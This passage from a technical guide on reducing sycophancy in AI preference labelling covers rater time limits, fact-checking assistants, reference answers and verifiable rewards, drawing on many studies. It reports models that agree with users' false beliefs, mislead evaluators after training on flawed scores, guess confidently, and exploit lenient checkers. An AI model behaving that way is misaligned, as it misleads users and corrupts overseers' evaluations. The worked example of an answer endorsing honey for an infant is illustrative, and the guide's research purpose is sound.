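Both studies took their reading questions from *QuALITY*, for which Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) recruited 45 crowdworkers to answer four-option questions about passages averaging roughly 3,900 words. In the timed version, workers could study the question for as long as they liked, but then saw the passage for only 40 seconds and had five more seconds to answer. They got 48.2% right. Workers with no time limit agreed with the accepted answer 91.2% of the time.

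If we correct for guessing as in the earlier GPQA calculation, the hurried readers knew about 31% of the answers and the unhurried readers about 88%. If they rated mixed pairs the way the hypothetical third party in that calculation did, the agreement win rate would be 48% for the hurried readers and 25% for the unhurried readers.

Pang and colleagues drew both groups from the same pool but didn't assign workers to them at random, and the unhurried task paid larger bonuses. The unhurried readers' votes also helped decide which answers counted as correct. That probably inflated their score only slightly, because the majority of three new readers matched the accepted answer on 93.5% of a separate sample. The 43-point gap is too large for these flaws to fully account for.

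Even so, hurrying reduced accuracy more on some questions than on others. The hurried workers got 83.8% right on check questions designed to be answerable in 45 seconds, for example by a keyword search. They also improved from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last without any extra time, probably because they learned better ways to search, though removing weak workers may also have contributed. For claims that one quick search can settle, training raters to search may be better value than a longer time limit.

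#### Grouping items that share a source

The unhurried readers took 50 to 60 minutes to read one passage and answer 20 questions about it, or about three minutes per question. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also had three minutes per question, but usually had to start on a new passage for each one. At 250 words a minute, they could have read only about a fifth of it.

A developer can therefore get careful reading at lower cost by grouping comparisons that depend on the same source, such as 20 pairs of medical answers covered by one clinical guideline. But a rater who misreads the guideline could mislabel the whole group. Pang and colleagues dealt with this by having someone else redo any passage on which a worker disagreed with the question writers at least 40% of the time. In preference labelling, including a few pairs with known answers in each group would serve the same purpose.

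### Are slower raters better?

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) show in *Bias in the Loop* that developers can be misled if they look for the right pace by checking existing logs to see whether slower raters are more accurate. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They had planted errors in some of the figures.

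The time people spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy (below 0.04). A link appeared only in a regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions. There, slower people were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures, but they also rejected more correct ones. People chose their own pace, so this may only mean that careful people are both slower and more accurate, in which case giving a careless person more time might change nothing.

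The needless rejections matter for sycophancy because a rater with extra time may find fault with answers that rightly agree with the user. This is another reason for a pilot to include pairs in which the user's claim is true.

People also didn't spend extra time on the tables that needed it. They took about 55 seconds per table whether the AI's figure was right or wrong, and whether they judged it correctly or not. They caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules, although a summary of the rules appeared on every screen. Raters who don't recognise a difficult item won't slow down for it, so the developer has to decide which items get more time.

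Beck and colleagues randomised how much work it took to reject a figure, and people marked fewer figures as wrong when they then had to enter the correct value. A labelling form that asks for an explanation only when the rater says the user is mistaken could discourage correction in the same way. The form should require the same amount of work whether the rater says the user is right or mistaken.

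### How long raters take

Ordinary preference judgments are quick. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) timed 32 professional annotators as they compared pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each judgment took 56 to 57 seconds on average, including reading a conversation of three to five turns. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers removed pauses of more than 30 seconds, and annotators may have been thinking during some of them. The annotators spent about five more minutes per item explaining their reasons aloud, but they had already chosen, so this couldn't have improved their choices.

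Longer answers take much more time to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to compare long answers to difficult questions about a document. They took 455 seconds when they also marked the phrases they liked or disliked and gave reasons. Even with that much time, they agreed only moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47), perhaps because some disagreements were about taste.

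For mixed pairs, a developer could ask raters to highlight the sentence in which each answer accepts or rejects the user's claim. This would direct raters' attention to those sentences and, going by CH-Wang and colleagues' timings, might add only about half a minute to a long comparison. They did not test whether highlighting would improve the rater's choice.

Developers who buy labels from a vendor should find out how long raters have for each item. A fixed fee per item acts as a time limit even when there is no timer. At $0.30 per comparison, someone who needs to earn $18 an hour has to finish one every minute. The contract should specify any timer and how raters are paid, and the vendor should report how long raters spent on each item.

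### Setting the limit

The best way to choose a time limit is to test several on pairs with known answers, as in the pilot described earlier, with raters assigned to the limits at random. Published limits are a poor guide because researchers sometimes make them too short on purpose. For example, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) gave people five minutes per QuALITY question so that they would have to rely on an AI assistant instead of reading the passage.

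Each time limit should be about double the previous one, because detecting the effect of small differences in time would require a very large pilot. The results in the table are invented.

| Limit | Chose endorsement of a false claim | Chose rejection of a true claim | Comparisons in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 58% | 12% | 6,000 |
| 2 minutes | 54% | 11% | 3,000 |
| 4 minutes | 47% | 11% | 1,500 |
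| 8 minutes | 42% | 13% | 750 |
| 16 minutes | 41% | 18% | 375 |

Two minutes would be too short here because the agreement win rate is still above 50%. Four minutes brings it below 50%, and eight lowers it by another five points but halves the number of labels. Going from eight to sixteen minutes gains almost nothing and makes raters more likely to reject true claims. A developer would choose four or eight minutes, depending on how much it needs the extra labels.

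By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting the fall from 54% to 47% takes about 800 judgments per time limit, before any adjustment for repeated judgments by the same rater. Detecting the fall from 42% to 41% would take about 38,000. The developer should therefore stop when a further gain would be too small to matter, rather than try to prove that it is zero.

The comparison should be between the time limits raters were assigned, not the time they took. Sorting raters by time taken would bring back the problem in Beck and colleagues' data, where careful people may have chosen to work more slowly. Time logs are still useful for checking whether a limit has any effect. If most raters given eight minutes finish in two, raising the limit to sixteen will change little.

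Hourly pay, such as the $35 an hour Khan and colleagues paid their raters, removes the financial reason to rush. The known pairs can then show which raters work slowly without being more accurate. A bonus for accuracy is less dependable. When Beck and colleagues offered one to the most accurate tenth of participants, accuracy didn't improve.

If the win rate levels off above 50% as raters get more time, they need something else. They may lack evidence, in which case search tools could help, or lack the knowledge to understand it. Or they may know which answer is true and still prefer the other one. Asking them separately whether the user's claim is true would distinguish this last problem from the first two.

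The developer should repeat the test with fresh answers after each round of training, because a time limit that was long enough to catch the old model's mistakes may be too short for the new model's. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the same limits of three or ten minutes throughout, and they accepted far more wrong outputs once the models had learned from flawed scores.

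## Giving raters fact-checking tools

Extra time helps only if raters have something to check a claim against, which a fact-checking tool can provide. The tool can be a search engine, software that collects quotations, or an AI assistant that also gives its own verdict. Tools should lower the agreement win rate when published sources settle the user's claim. They can do little to check a claim such as "my sister had no right to be upset".

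No published experiment appears to have measured how fact-checking tools affect raters' choices between mixed pairs. In the closest studies, people judged single claims or sentences, and the results depended heavily on what the tool showed them.

### Checking a mixed pair claim by claim

Suppose a user writes that honey is natural and therefore safe for an eight-month-old with a cough, and asks how much to give. Answer A agrees and suggests half a teaspoon at bedtime, adding that honey soothes coughs in children, kills some bacteria and contains antioxidants. Answer B explains that babies under 12 months shouldn't have honey because it can contain spores that cause infant botulism, a rare but serious illness.

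The rater, or a program, first splits both answers into separate claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. "It's safe" becomes "Honey is safe for an eight-month-old." The list of claims must include whatever the user asserted, even if an answer only implies it. If Answer A gave a dose and never mentioned safety, it would still imply that the user's claim is true.

The next step is to search for evidence on each claim, and the rater then marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

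| Claim | Where it appears | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Honey is safe for an eight-month-old | User's message, answer A | Contradicted |
| Honey soothes coughs in children | Answer A | Supported for children over one |
| Honey kills some bacteria | Answer A | Supported |
| Honey contains antioxidants | Answer A | Supported |
| Babies under 12 months shouldn't have honey | Answer B | Supported |
| Honey can contain spores that cause infant botulism | Answer B | Supported |

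Finally, the rater should compare the answers, starting with the user's claim, because the parent will act on it. A rater who only counted true statements would choose answer A, which makes three, over answer B, which makes two.

#### Earlier versions of the procedure

OpenAI used a similar procedure for *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021), a version of GPT-3 trained to search the web and attach quoted passages to its answers. Contractors rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well they supported each claim, and then chose the better answer. They didn't have to check the facts independently, which the researchers thought would be difficult and subjective. Even so, each comparison took about ten minutes, which costs $3 at $18 an hour.

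DeepMind's GopherCite made its quotations easier to check by requiring the model to copy them word for word. But a real quotation can still support a false answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) tested the system on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common falsehoods. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by their quotations, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. Some of the quotations came from satire or described fictional worlds.

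Later systems used a language model to do the checking. The best known is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which splits an answer into facts, searches for each one and checks whether the results support it. Lower cost was a large part of the appeal. *FactAlign* (2024), which used a similar checker to train models, describes human checking of long answers as very costly. It also searched Wikipedia instead of the whole web to save money, which narrowed its coverage.

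### Showing raters evidence or a verdict

An assistant that has searched for evidence can show raters everything it found and concluded, or only part of it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, compared these options in the most detailed study so far. Crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users was accurate, and their answers were checked against the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers. With web search but no assistant, crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time.

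The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search for evidence, select word-for-word quotations, reason about each claim and give an overall verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the assistant's confidence. Without human input, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time.

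People have little to add where the assistant is nearly always right, so the main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. On these it was right only 60.5% of the time. The researchers ran ten experiments, each with a separate group averaging 72 people. One group had no assistance, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output. The table shows three of the ten experiments.

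| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is an estimate worked out from the rest of its row and the assistant's 60.5% accuracy.)

The last row shows over-reliance, accepting a tool's verdict without checking it, even when it is wrong. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did best when the assistant was right and worst when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Showing the verdict with a confidence score, but no evidence, also made raters significantly worse when the assistant was wrong. With the verdict alone, the drop was too small to rule out chance.

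Search results and selected quotations, shown together, were the only form of assistance that helped raters when the assistant was right without hurting them when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results scored 68.7%, about the same as those with no help, so the improvement seems to have come from the quotations. Another group saw two versions of the output arguing for opposite verdicts and scored 64.9%, perhaps because they had so much to read.

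Raters repeated the assistant's mistakes even though the screen warned them that its output could be misleading and its verdict incorrect. In a follow-up, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for 80% accuracy, but raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still did so.

The evidence that wrong verdicts mislead raters is stronger than the evidence that quotations help them. If quotations had no effect, a gain as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with the unassisted group, so a standard correction would require a probability below about 0.6%. The gain also disappeared in a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice. In that round, showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A developer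 should therefore retest an assistant as its raters improve.

When people given quotations judged the 280 doubtful sentences and the assistant judged the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no assistance. Practice may explain part of the difference, because the group with quotations included people who had taken part in earlier rounds.

Unlike in preference labelling, raters in this task judged one sentence at a time, and no user had stated a belief that the sentence might agree with. When one answer corrects a user's belief and the other endorses it, the correction may already contain the explanation that a quotation would supply, which would make the tool less useful. But raters might need outside evidence to see that a persuasive endorsement is wrong.

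#### Convincing explanations of the wrong verdict

An earlier experiment found the same pattern with a weaker assistant. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each that other people had written to fool readers. Half the claims were true. The crowdworkers judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with ten Wikipedia passages and 74% with a paragraph in which ChatGPT said whether the claim was true and why. Reading the paragraph took one minute per claim, and reading the passages took two and a half minutes.

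The similar averages conceal a large difference on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People followed wrong explanations partly because they contained quotations from the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were faulty. Showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance on ChatGPT, but it also made them less accurate when ChatGPT was right, because ChatGPT could produce a convincing argument for a false claim.

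A guessing correction like the one used for GPQA suggests that people knew 18% of the answers without the passages and 46% with them. If they rated mixed pairs the way the hypothetical third party described earlier does, the passages would lower the agreement win rate from 53% to 42%, so training would discourage agreement with the false belief instead of rewarding it.

If people's accuracy in each column stayed the same, they would judge claims more accurately with ChatGPT's explanation than with the passages whenever ChatGPT was right on more than about 70% of the claims. It was right on 78%, and current models should do better, so showing raters an assistant's verdict could well make labels more accurate on a random sample of claims.

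However, the assistant may be less accurate on mixed pairs than on claims in general. Each pair contains a false statement written by a chatbot, and an assistant built on a similar model may make the same mistake. Suppose the assistant is right on 90% of all claims but only 60% of those in mixed pairs. By Si and colleagues' figures, its explanations would beat the passages by about 5 percentage points overall but lose to them by about 3 on mixed pairs. A developer who tested the assistant on ordinary claims would therefore choose to show raters the explanations, even though the passages would work better for mixed pairs.

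#### Evidence one click away

More recent work suggests that explanations needn't increase over-reliance if raters can easily see the evidence behind them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people consider eight claims each. Everyone saw an AI system's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the third read neither.

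The researchers chose claims so that the system was wrong on half of them. People accepted its verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants opened the documents far more often than people in earlier studies clicked links to outside pages (10 to 28%). Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. But 83% of those without an explanation did so for every claim, compared with 55 to 57% of those who had one.

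Warren and colleagues' results differ from Jain and colleagues' partly because the tasks differed. Warren and colleagues asked people either to use the AI's verdict or to call for more research, so anyone with doubts had an easy alternative. Jain and colleagues asked raters to reach their own verdict and to avoid skipping sentences. A preference label also requires a choice, unless the form allows raters to mark a pair as unresolved. Everyone in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without that verdict.

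Together, the three experiments support showing short quotations beside the answers, with the surrounding text one click away, and hiding the assistant's verdict until the rater has chosen. The developer can then compare the rater's choice with the verdict and have a second person look at disagreements. Asking the same rater to reconsider after seeing the verdict would bring back the risk of over-reliance.

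Jain and colleagues' raters took longer with every form of assistance, and those who saw quotations in a follow-up round completed about 15 sentences an hour. At that pace and $18 an hour, checking only the user's claim in the honey example would cost $1.20, and checking all six claims would cost about $7. Raters should therefore start with the user's claim and check the others only if it doesn't settle the comparison.

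### Automated raters with web search and code

Tools can also help language models that act as raters. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built an automated rater that first selects the tools that suit a pair of answers. It can check facts with a method based on SAFE, run code, or check calculations. A language model then uses the results to choose an answer. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary automated rater instead.

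To test fact-checking, the researchers generated 100 pairs of long factual answers and planted one to three errors, such as wrong names or dates, in one answer of each pair. GPT-4o picked the answer without planted errors 63% of the time when the prompt only asked which was better, and the system with tools did so 81% of the time. But with a more detailed prompt, GPT-4o reached 78% without tools, and the corresponding system with tools reached 80%. Three human annotators averaged about 77%, excluding ties. They called ties 18% of the time, and counting each tie as half right lowers their score to 72%.

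Much of the gain came from a better prompt, which gave fuller instructions and told the model to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. Without that step, a model can choose by style, as people do. Writing an answer makes it recall what it knows about the subject, and it can then check the responses' names and dates against that. GPT-4o probably knew many of the facts that the planted errors contradicted, so a search could help only with the rest. This explanation is an inference, because Findeis and colleagues didn't test the parts of the prompt separately.

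The figures of 78% and 80% also don't show what search adds to a good prompt, because they compare a well-prompted model with a model that has search, and nobody tested the two together. The system with tools made its final choice with its own prompt and fell back on the ordinary rater for only about 2% of these pairs, so its scores of 81% and 80% come from almost the same system. With 100 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a 2-point difference could easily be chance.

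Tools helped much more with code. For 310 competition problems, the researchers paired a correct program with a wrong one written by GPT-4. Automated raters without tools chose the correct program 26 to 42% of the time, worse than guessing. They may have favoured code that resembled their own. Running the programs raised the well-prompted GPT-4o's score from 38% to 72%.

Tools had mixed results in mathematics. On one set of hard problems, the detailed prompt alone beat every version with tools, while on another, adding tools to that prompt raised the score from 88% to 93%. On easy coding tasks, where the models were already right over 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Giving GPT-4o access to search and code, without the steps that told it when and how to use them, did not notably improve results on any of the four datasets tested.

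All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The results still make it sensible to improve the prompt first and then measure what the tools add. For mixed pairs, the prompt could give the model the user's question without the user's opinion and have it write an answer before it sees the two candidates. Findeis and colleagues' pairs did not involve mistaken users, so this version needs to be tested separately.

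### How tool-assisted labels go wrong

A rater can search in a way that confirms what the user already believes. Someone who types "honey benefits child cough" will find accurate pages that support answer A and may never see a warning about babies. Automated searches have the same weakness. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. A person or model that hasn't seen the user's opinion should write a neutral query, such as "honey infants under 12 months". A second query should look for evidence against the claim. Recording the queries lets reviewers spot one-sided searches.

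The sources a tool finds may be unreliable. WebGPT once told a questioner that the power of thought can make wishes come true, which its developers present as an example of quoting an unreliable source. Findeis and colleagues' checker also relies on a language model's judgment of search results. Hiding sources doesn't make people neutral about the evidence. When Warren and colleagues withheld source names, some participants took statistics as a sign of credibility. The tool should show the publisher and date, and raters should assess the source before they judge the claim. Developers can also list preferred sources for each subject, such as national health agencies for infant feeding. If the search finds only poor sources, raters should leave the claim unresolved.

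A careful selection of true statements can mislead. Answer A's remarks about coughs, bacteria and antioxidants are accurate, and they make its dangerous advice sound well informed. One of Warren and colleagues' test claims was that a windmill could never produce as much energy as it took to build. The claim misrepresented a quotation, which said that a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training method rewarded models for choosing references that raters would find convincing, even if those references misrepresented the evidence as a whole. Raters should therefore see the text around each quotation and record on the form what the user would believe or do after reading the answer. In the honey example, they would record that the parent would give honey to a baby.

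Raters may check every fact and still choose by tone. WebGPT's contractors could mark in detail how well each claim was supported, but training used only their final choice, which also reflected usefulness and coherence. In Menick and colleagues' comparisons with human-written answers, raters' preferences often followed an answer's structure instead of its content. As with third-party ratings, correctness should decide the label, starting with whether each answer judges the user's claim correctly, and raters' overall preference should only break ties. The developer should still record that preference to identify raters who often mark a claim as false and then prefer the answer that endorses it, since they need new instructions.

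A fact-checking assistant may make the same mistakes as the chatbot, particularly if both come from the same developer or learned from similar text. Their agreement is then weak evidence that a claim is true. Running the assistant many times doesn't solve this, because a model that has firmly learned a misconception will confidently repeat it. A developer can reduce the risk by using an assistant from a different model family and by measuring its accuracy on claims that the chatbot got wrong. People should also check a random sample of the cases where the assistant supports the answer that agrees with the user. When the correct answer is already known, raters can use it as a reference instead of the assistant's verdict.

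## Supplying reference answers and automatic checks

A developer who knows the correct answer to a question can give this reference answer to human raters or to a language model acting as the judge, so they don't have to search for it. The developer can also replace preference labels with scores from a program, which might compare the final line of each answer with the reference or run unit tests on code. Researchers call such a score a verifiable reward.

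These uses remove different causes of sycophantic labels.

| Use of the reference | Rater doesn't know the truth | Rater shares the user's false belief | Rater knows the truth but prefers agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater sees it | Mostly removed | Removed if the rater trusts the reference | Remains unless the instructions put correctness first |
| Automated judge sees it | Mostly removed | Mostly removed | May remain |
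| Program checks against it | No rater involved | No rater involved | No rater involved, but the score covers only what the program checks |

### Showing the reference to human raters

Raters can use a reference to see which answer is true, but the instructions must specify how much truth should count. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) give a good example of such instructions in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions with known answers, and each question can be shown with a misleading hint, such as a user's wrong guess. To check their automatic scoring, they asked annotators with science or engineering degrees to compare pairs of responses.

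The annotators saw the task, the reference answer and two anonymous responses. They could choose either response, call a tie, or mark "both bad / cannot judge". They were to judge correctness first, and to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the two responses were equally correct and had handled the hint equally well. If the hint was misleading, they were to prefer the response that resisted it and gave the reference answer.

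On 250 pairs with misleading hints, the annotators' verdicts matched the program's 99.6% of the time. People can evidently follow the rule, but the audit doesn't show how much the rule or the reference helped, because every annotator had both. The correct answers were only letters, numbers or yes/no, and nobody used the labels for training.

The earlier formula for the agreement win rate shows why the rule matters. Suppose a reference raises the share of raters who know the truth to 95%, but raters choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time whether they know the truth or not. The win rate stays at 60%, so the reference achieves nothing. If a correctness-first rule cuts the informed raters' figure to 10%, the win rate falls to 12.5%. (These numbers are invented.)

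For the user who thinks the sun looks yellow from space, the rating form could include the fact that sunlight is white outside the atmosphere, and the rater could choose the answer that would leave the user believing this fact. If both answers would, the rater picks the clearer and kinder one. If neither would, the rater marks both as bad, and the developer leaves the pair out of training or generates a better answer.

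Raters can still disagree with each other when they have a reference answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had three people grade each of 1,200 model answers, mostly on business and finance, against a full worked solution. All three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of answers, and 14% ended with no consensus or a consensus of "not sure". Any mistake made the whole answer wrong under the grading rules, so asking only whether an answer corrects the user's claim should produce fewer disputes.

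### Giving the reference to an automated judge

Krumdick and colleagues mainly wanted to find out when a language model can replace those human graders. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Judge models then read pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and chose the one they rated more correct. The table shows their agreement with the human graders as kappa.

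| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

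If we ignore ties, a kappa of 0.16 means choosing the correct answer about 58% of the time, and 0.83 means about 92%. Without a reference, the judges were reliable only on questions they could answer themselves. When they worked from their own wrong answers, they usually did even worse, probably because they favoured responses with the same mistake.

Newer judges can answer more questions, so they need references less often. But a developer can't tell from a judge's verdicts which questions the judge would have answered incorrectly.

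Experts can check a model's draft answers instead of writing every reference by hand, which matters because each of the finance questions took about an hour to write, clean and verify. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had confirmed them, and 0.46 with no reference. The researchers warn that a judge favours its own responses more when its own answer is the reference, so a different model should write the drafts.

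None of these questions came from a user with a false belief. A model judge given the correct answer may still reward agreement with the user, so the correctness-first rule is as necessary for it as for a human rater.

### Replacing the label with a verifiable reward

A reward model trained on preference labels can learn what Shapira and colleagues call an "agreement is good" rule. A program that compares answers with a reference avoids this problem because it doesn't learn from preference labels. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, their models became much less misleading than those trained on flawed scores, though the experiment didn't measure sycophancy.

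#### Sycophancy before and after

The clearest direct measurement comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which tested OLMo-3-7B, an open model, after each stage of its training. After the model correctly answered each of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, a simulated user objected in one of 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after training to imitate good answers, and 32% of the time after training on preference pairs. The rate then stayed about the same through training on verifiable rewards.

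Verifiable rewards therefore neither caused nor removed this model's sycophancy. The result comes from one small model that had already been through preference training, so it doesn't show what would have happened if verifiable rewards had replaced that training.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the effect of training on sycophancy varies by recipe. In OLMo-2, the tendency to give in to an unsupported objection rose at every stage up to the released model. In Tülu-3, it was highest after the imitation stage, and preference training then reduced it. The study can't show which part of each recipe was responsible.

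Yao and colleagues also show how a before-and-after test can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's influence exceeds the model's lead, which is the gap in log-odds between its own answer and the user's. Suppose "I think the answer is B" moves the log-odds by 2 towards B. A model with a lead of 1 would switch to B but one with a lead of 6 wouldn't, even though the user influenced both equally. Later training made the leads 2 to 20 times larger, so models could appear less sycophantic only because they were more certain. Greater certainty also makes models less likely to accept valid corrections when they are wrong.

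Certainty did much less to stop a model from changing its answer when the user replied with a different one. When this happened, OLMo-2 gave up all the answers it had been most certain of, at every stage after its initial pretraining. Developers should therefore test how models respond to objections during a conversation as well as to opinions in the first message, and compare models on questions where they favor their answers by similar margins.

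Longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce sycophancy either. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compared three models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, all three were more likely to go from an uncertain answer to agreeing with the user's false belief, at a rate that reached 56.1% for Qwen. They were less likely to go from a correct answer to an uncertain one, but the effect on switching from correct to wrong varied. Because the study only switched reasoning on and off, it doesn't measure the effect of training on verifiable rewards.

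#### Why neutral questions may not teach resistance

Most training questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, don't come with a user's opinion attached. A model earns its reward by solving the problem and never has to choose between the right answer and the user's, so it can become excellent at mathematics while remaining just as likely to give in to users.

Correct labels on neutral questions can make sycophancy worse. Blank and colleagues found almost no conversations in OLMo-3's preference data in which a user disputed a fact, and none that rewarded giving in. But in half of the data, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small model wrote every rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on that half produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

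A reference can confirm that the preferred answer in every pair is correct without revealing that those answers always come from the more sycophantic model. Developers should therefore also measure how sycophantic the models that wrote the answers are, and avoid always taking the preferred answer from the more sycophantic one. Swapping the labels isn't a remedy, since it trains the model towards worse answers.

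#### Adding mistaken users to checkable questions

A developer can teach a model to resist sycophancy more directly by adding users' assertions to questions that have a reference answer. For a question whose answer is 42, one version would contain no opinion, one would say "I'm fairly sure it's 36", one would say "I'm fairly sure it's 42", and one would add an irrelevant remark. The program rewards 42 in every version. If users are right in half of the versions with an opinion, always agreeing is rewarded in half of those versions and always disagreeing in at most half, so the model has to solve the problem to be rewarded every time.

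Sun and colleagues tested a similar mixture, using preference pairs instead of a verifiable reward. They found questions that a model answered correctly until they added a misleading hint, then trained it to prefer the correct response whether the prompt contained a misleading hint, a correct hint, an irrelevant hint or no hint.

| Model and training | Accuracy with misleading hint | Accuracy with correct hint |
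|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 62.5% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, misleading hints only | 80.5% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, all four versions | 80.7% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 54.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, misleading hints only | 63.3% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, all four versions | 63.1% | 80.0% |

("Untrained" here means without this extra training.) Training only on misleading hints made the Llama model less likely to follow good hints too. The balanced mixture gave the same resistance to misleading hints without this side effect, which is a strong reason to include users who are right in the training data.

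The gains barely carried over to a separate test of sycophancy based on Sharma and colleagues' work. Qwen's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 60.3%, and it followed the user's bias 18.0% of the time before and after. Llama hardly changed. With 300 questions, differences this small could be due to chance. Resistance learned on short questions may not extend to open conversation.

The form of the assertion also matters. GPT-5.5 abandoned none of its correct answers when the hint was a user's belief, but 18% when the hint looked like an answer key and 26% when it looked like a retrieved document. Training questions should therefore include cases where users cite documents and, given Yao and colleagues' results, cases where users object after the model has answered.

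#### Confident guessing

A program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else never penalises a guess. In the position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on such scores often replaces "I don't know" with confident errors. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning left 63. On questions that both attempted, accuracy was about the same (17.4% and 17.1%).

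Verifiable rewards weren't the only cause, because a version trained only to imitate another model's reasoning left just 76 questions unanswered. Answering more questions also doesn't necessarily make a model less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 left far fewer questions unanswered than DeepSeek-V3, but was more accurate on the questions both attempted, and its confidence matched its accuracy better.

When a model is unsure, agreeing with the user may be its best guess. If users in the training questions are right 70% of the time, a model that can't solve a problem scores higher on average by agreeing than by admitting doubt. Including equal numbers of right and wrong user assertions removes that advantage. A developer can also give 1 point for a right answer, subtract c points for a wrong one, and give 0 for "I'm not sure". Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right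 exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. Tu and colleagues recommend reporting unanswered questions and calibration alongside accuracy, so that readers can see when a gain comes from guessing more.

#### Checkers that accept wrong answers

An automatic check may accept a wrong answer. Suppose a program only searches for the word "white" in replies to the user who thinks the sun looks yellow from space. It would accept "You're right, it's yellow, though some people call it white", and training would then reward that sycophantic reply.

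*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows how training can raise the average reward while making the model less accurate. If the program accepts a share p of answers, and a share q of those are wrong, the model is correct p(1 − q) of the time. Suppose training raises p from 60% to 80% but also raises q from 10% to 40%. The average reward rises by a third, while the share of correct answers falls from 54% to 48%. The problem can compound, because accepted errors contribute more to the next round of training as they become more common.

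The researchers also prove that a developer can't detect this from the training record, however detailed, because the prompts, answers and program's verdicts would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Someone has to check a sample of accepted answers by other means. When Moya and colleagues used such checks to correct the training of a language model, accepted errors fell and correct answers became more common. Their theory assumes that the program never rejects a correct answer, but real checkers sometimes do.

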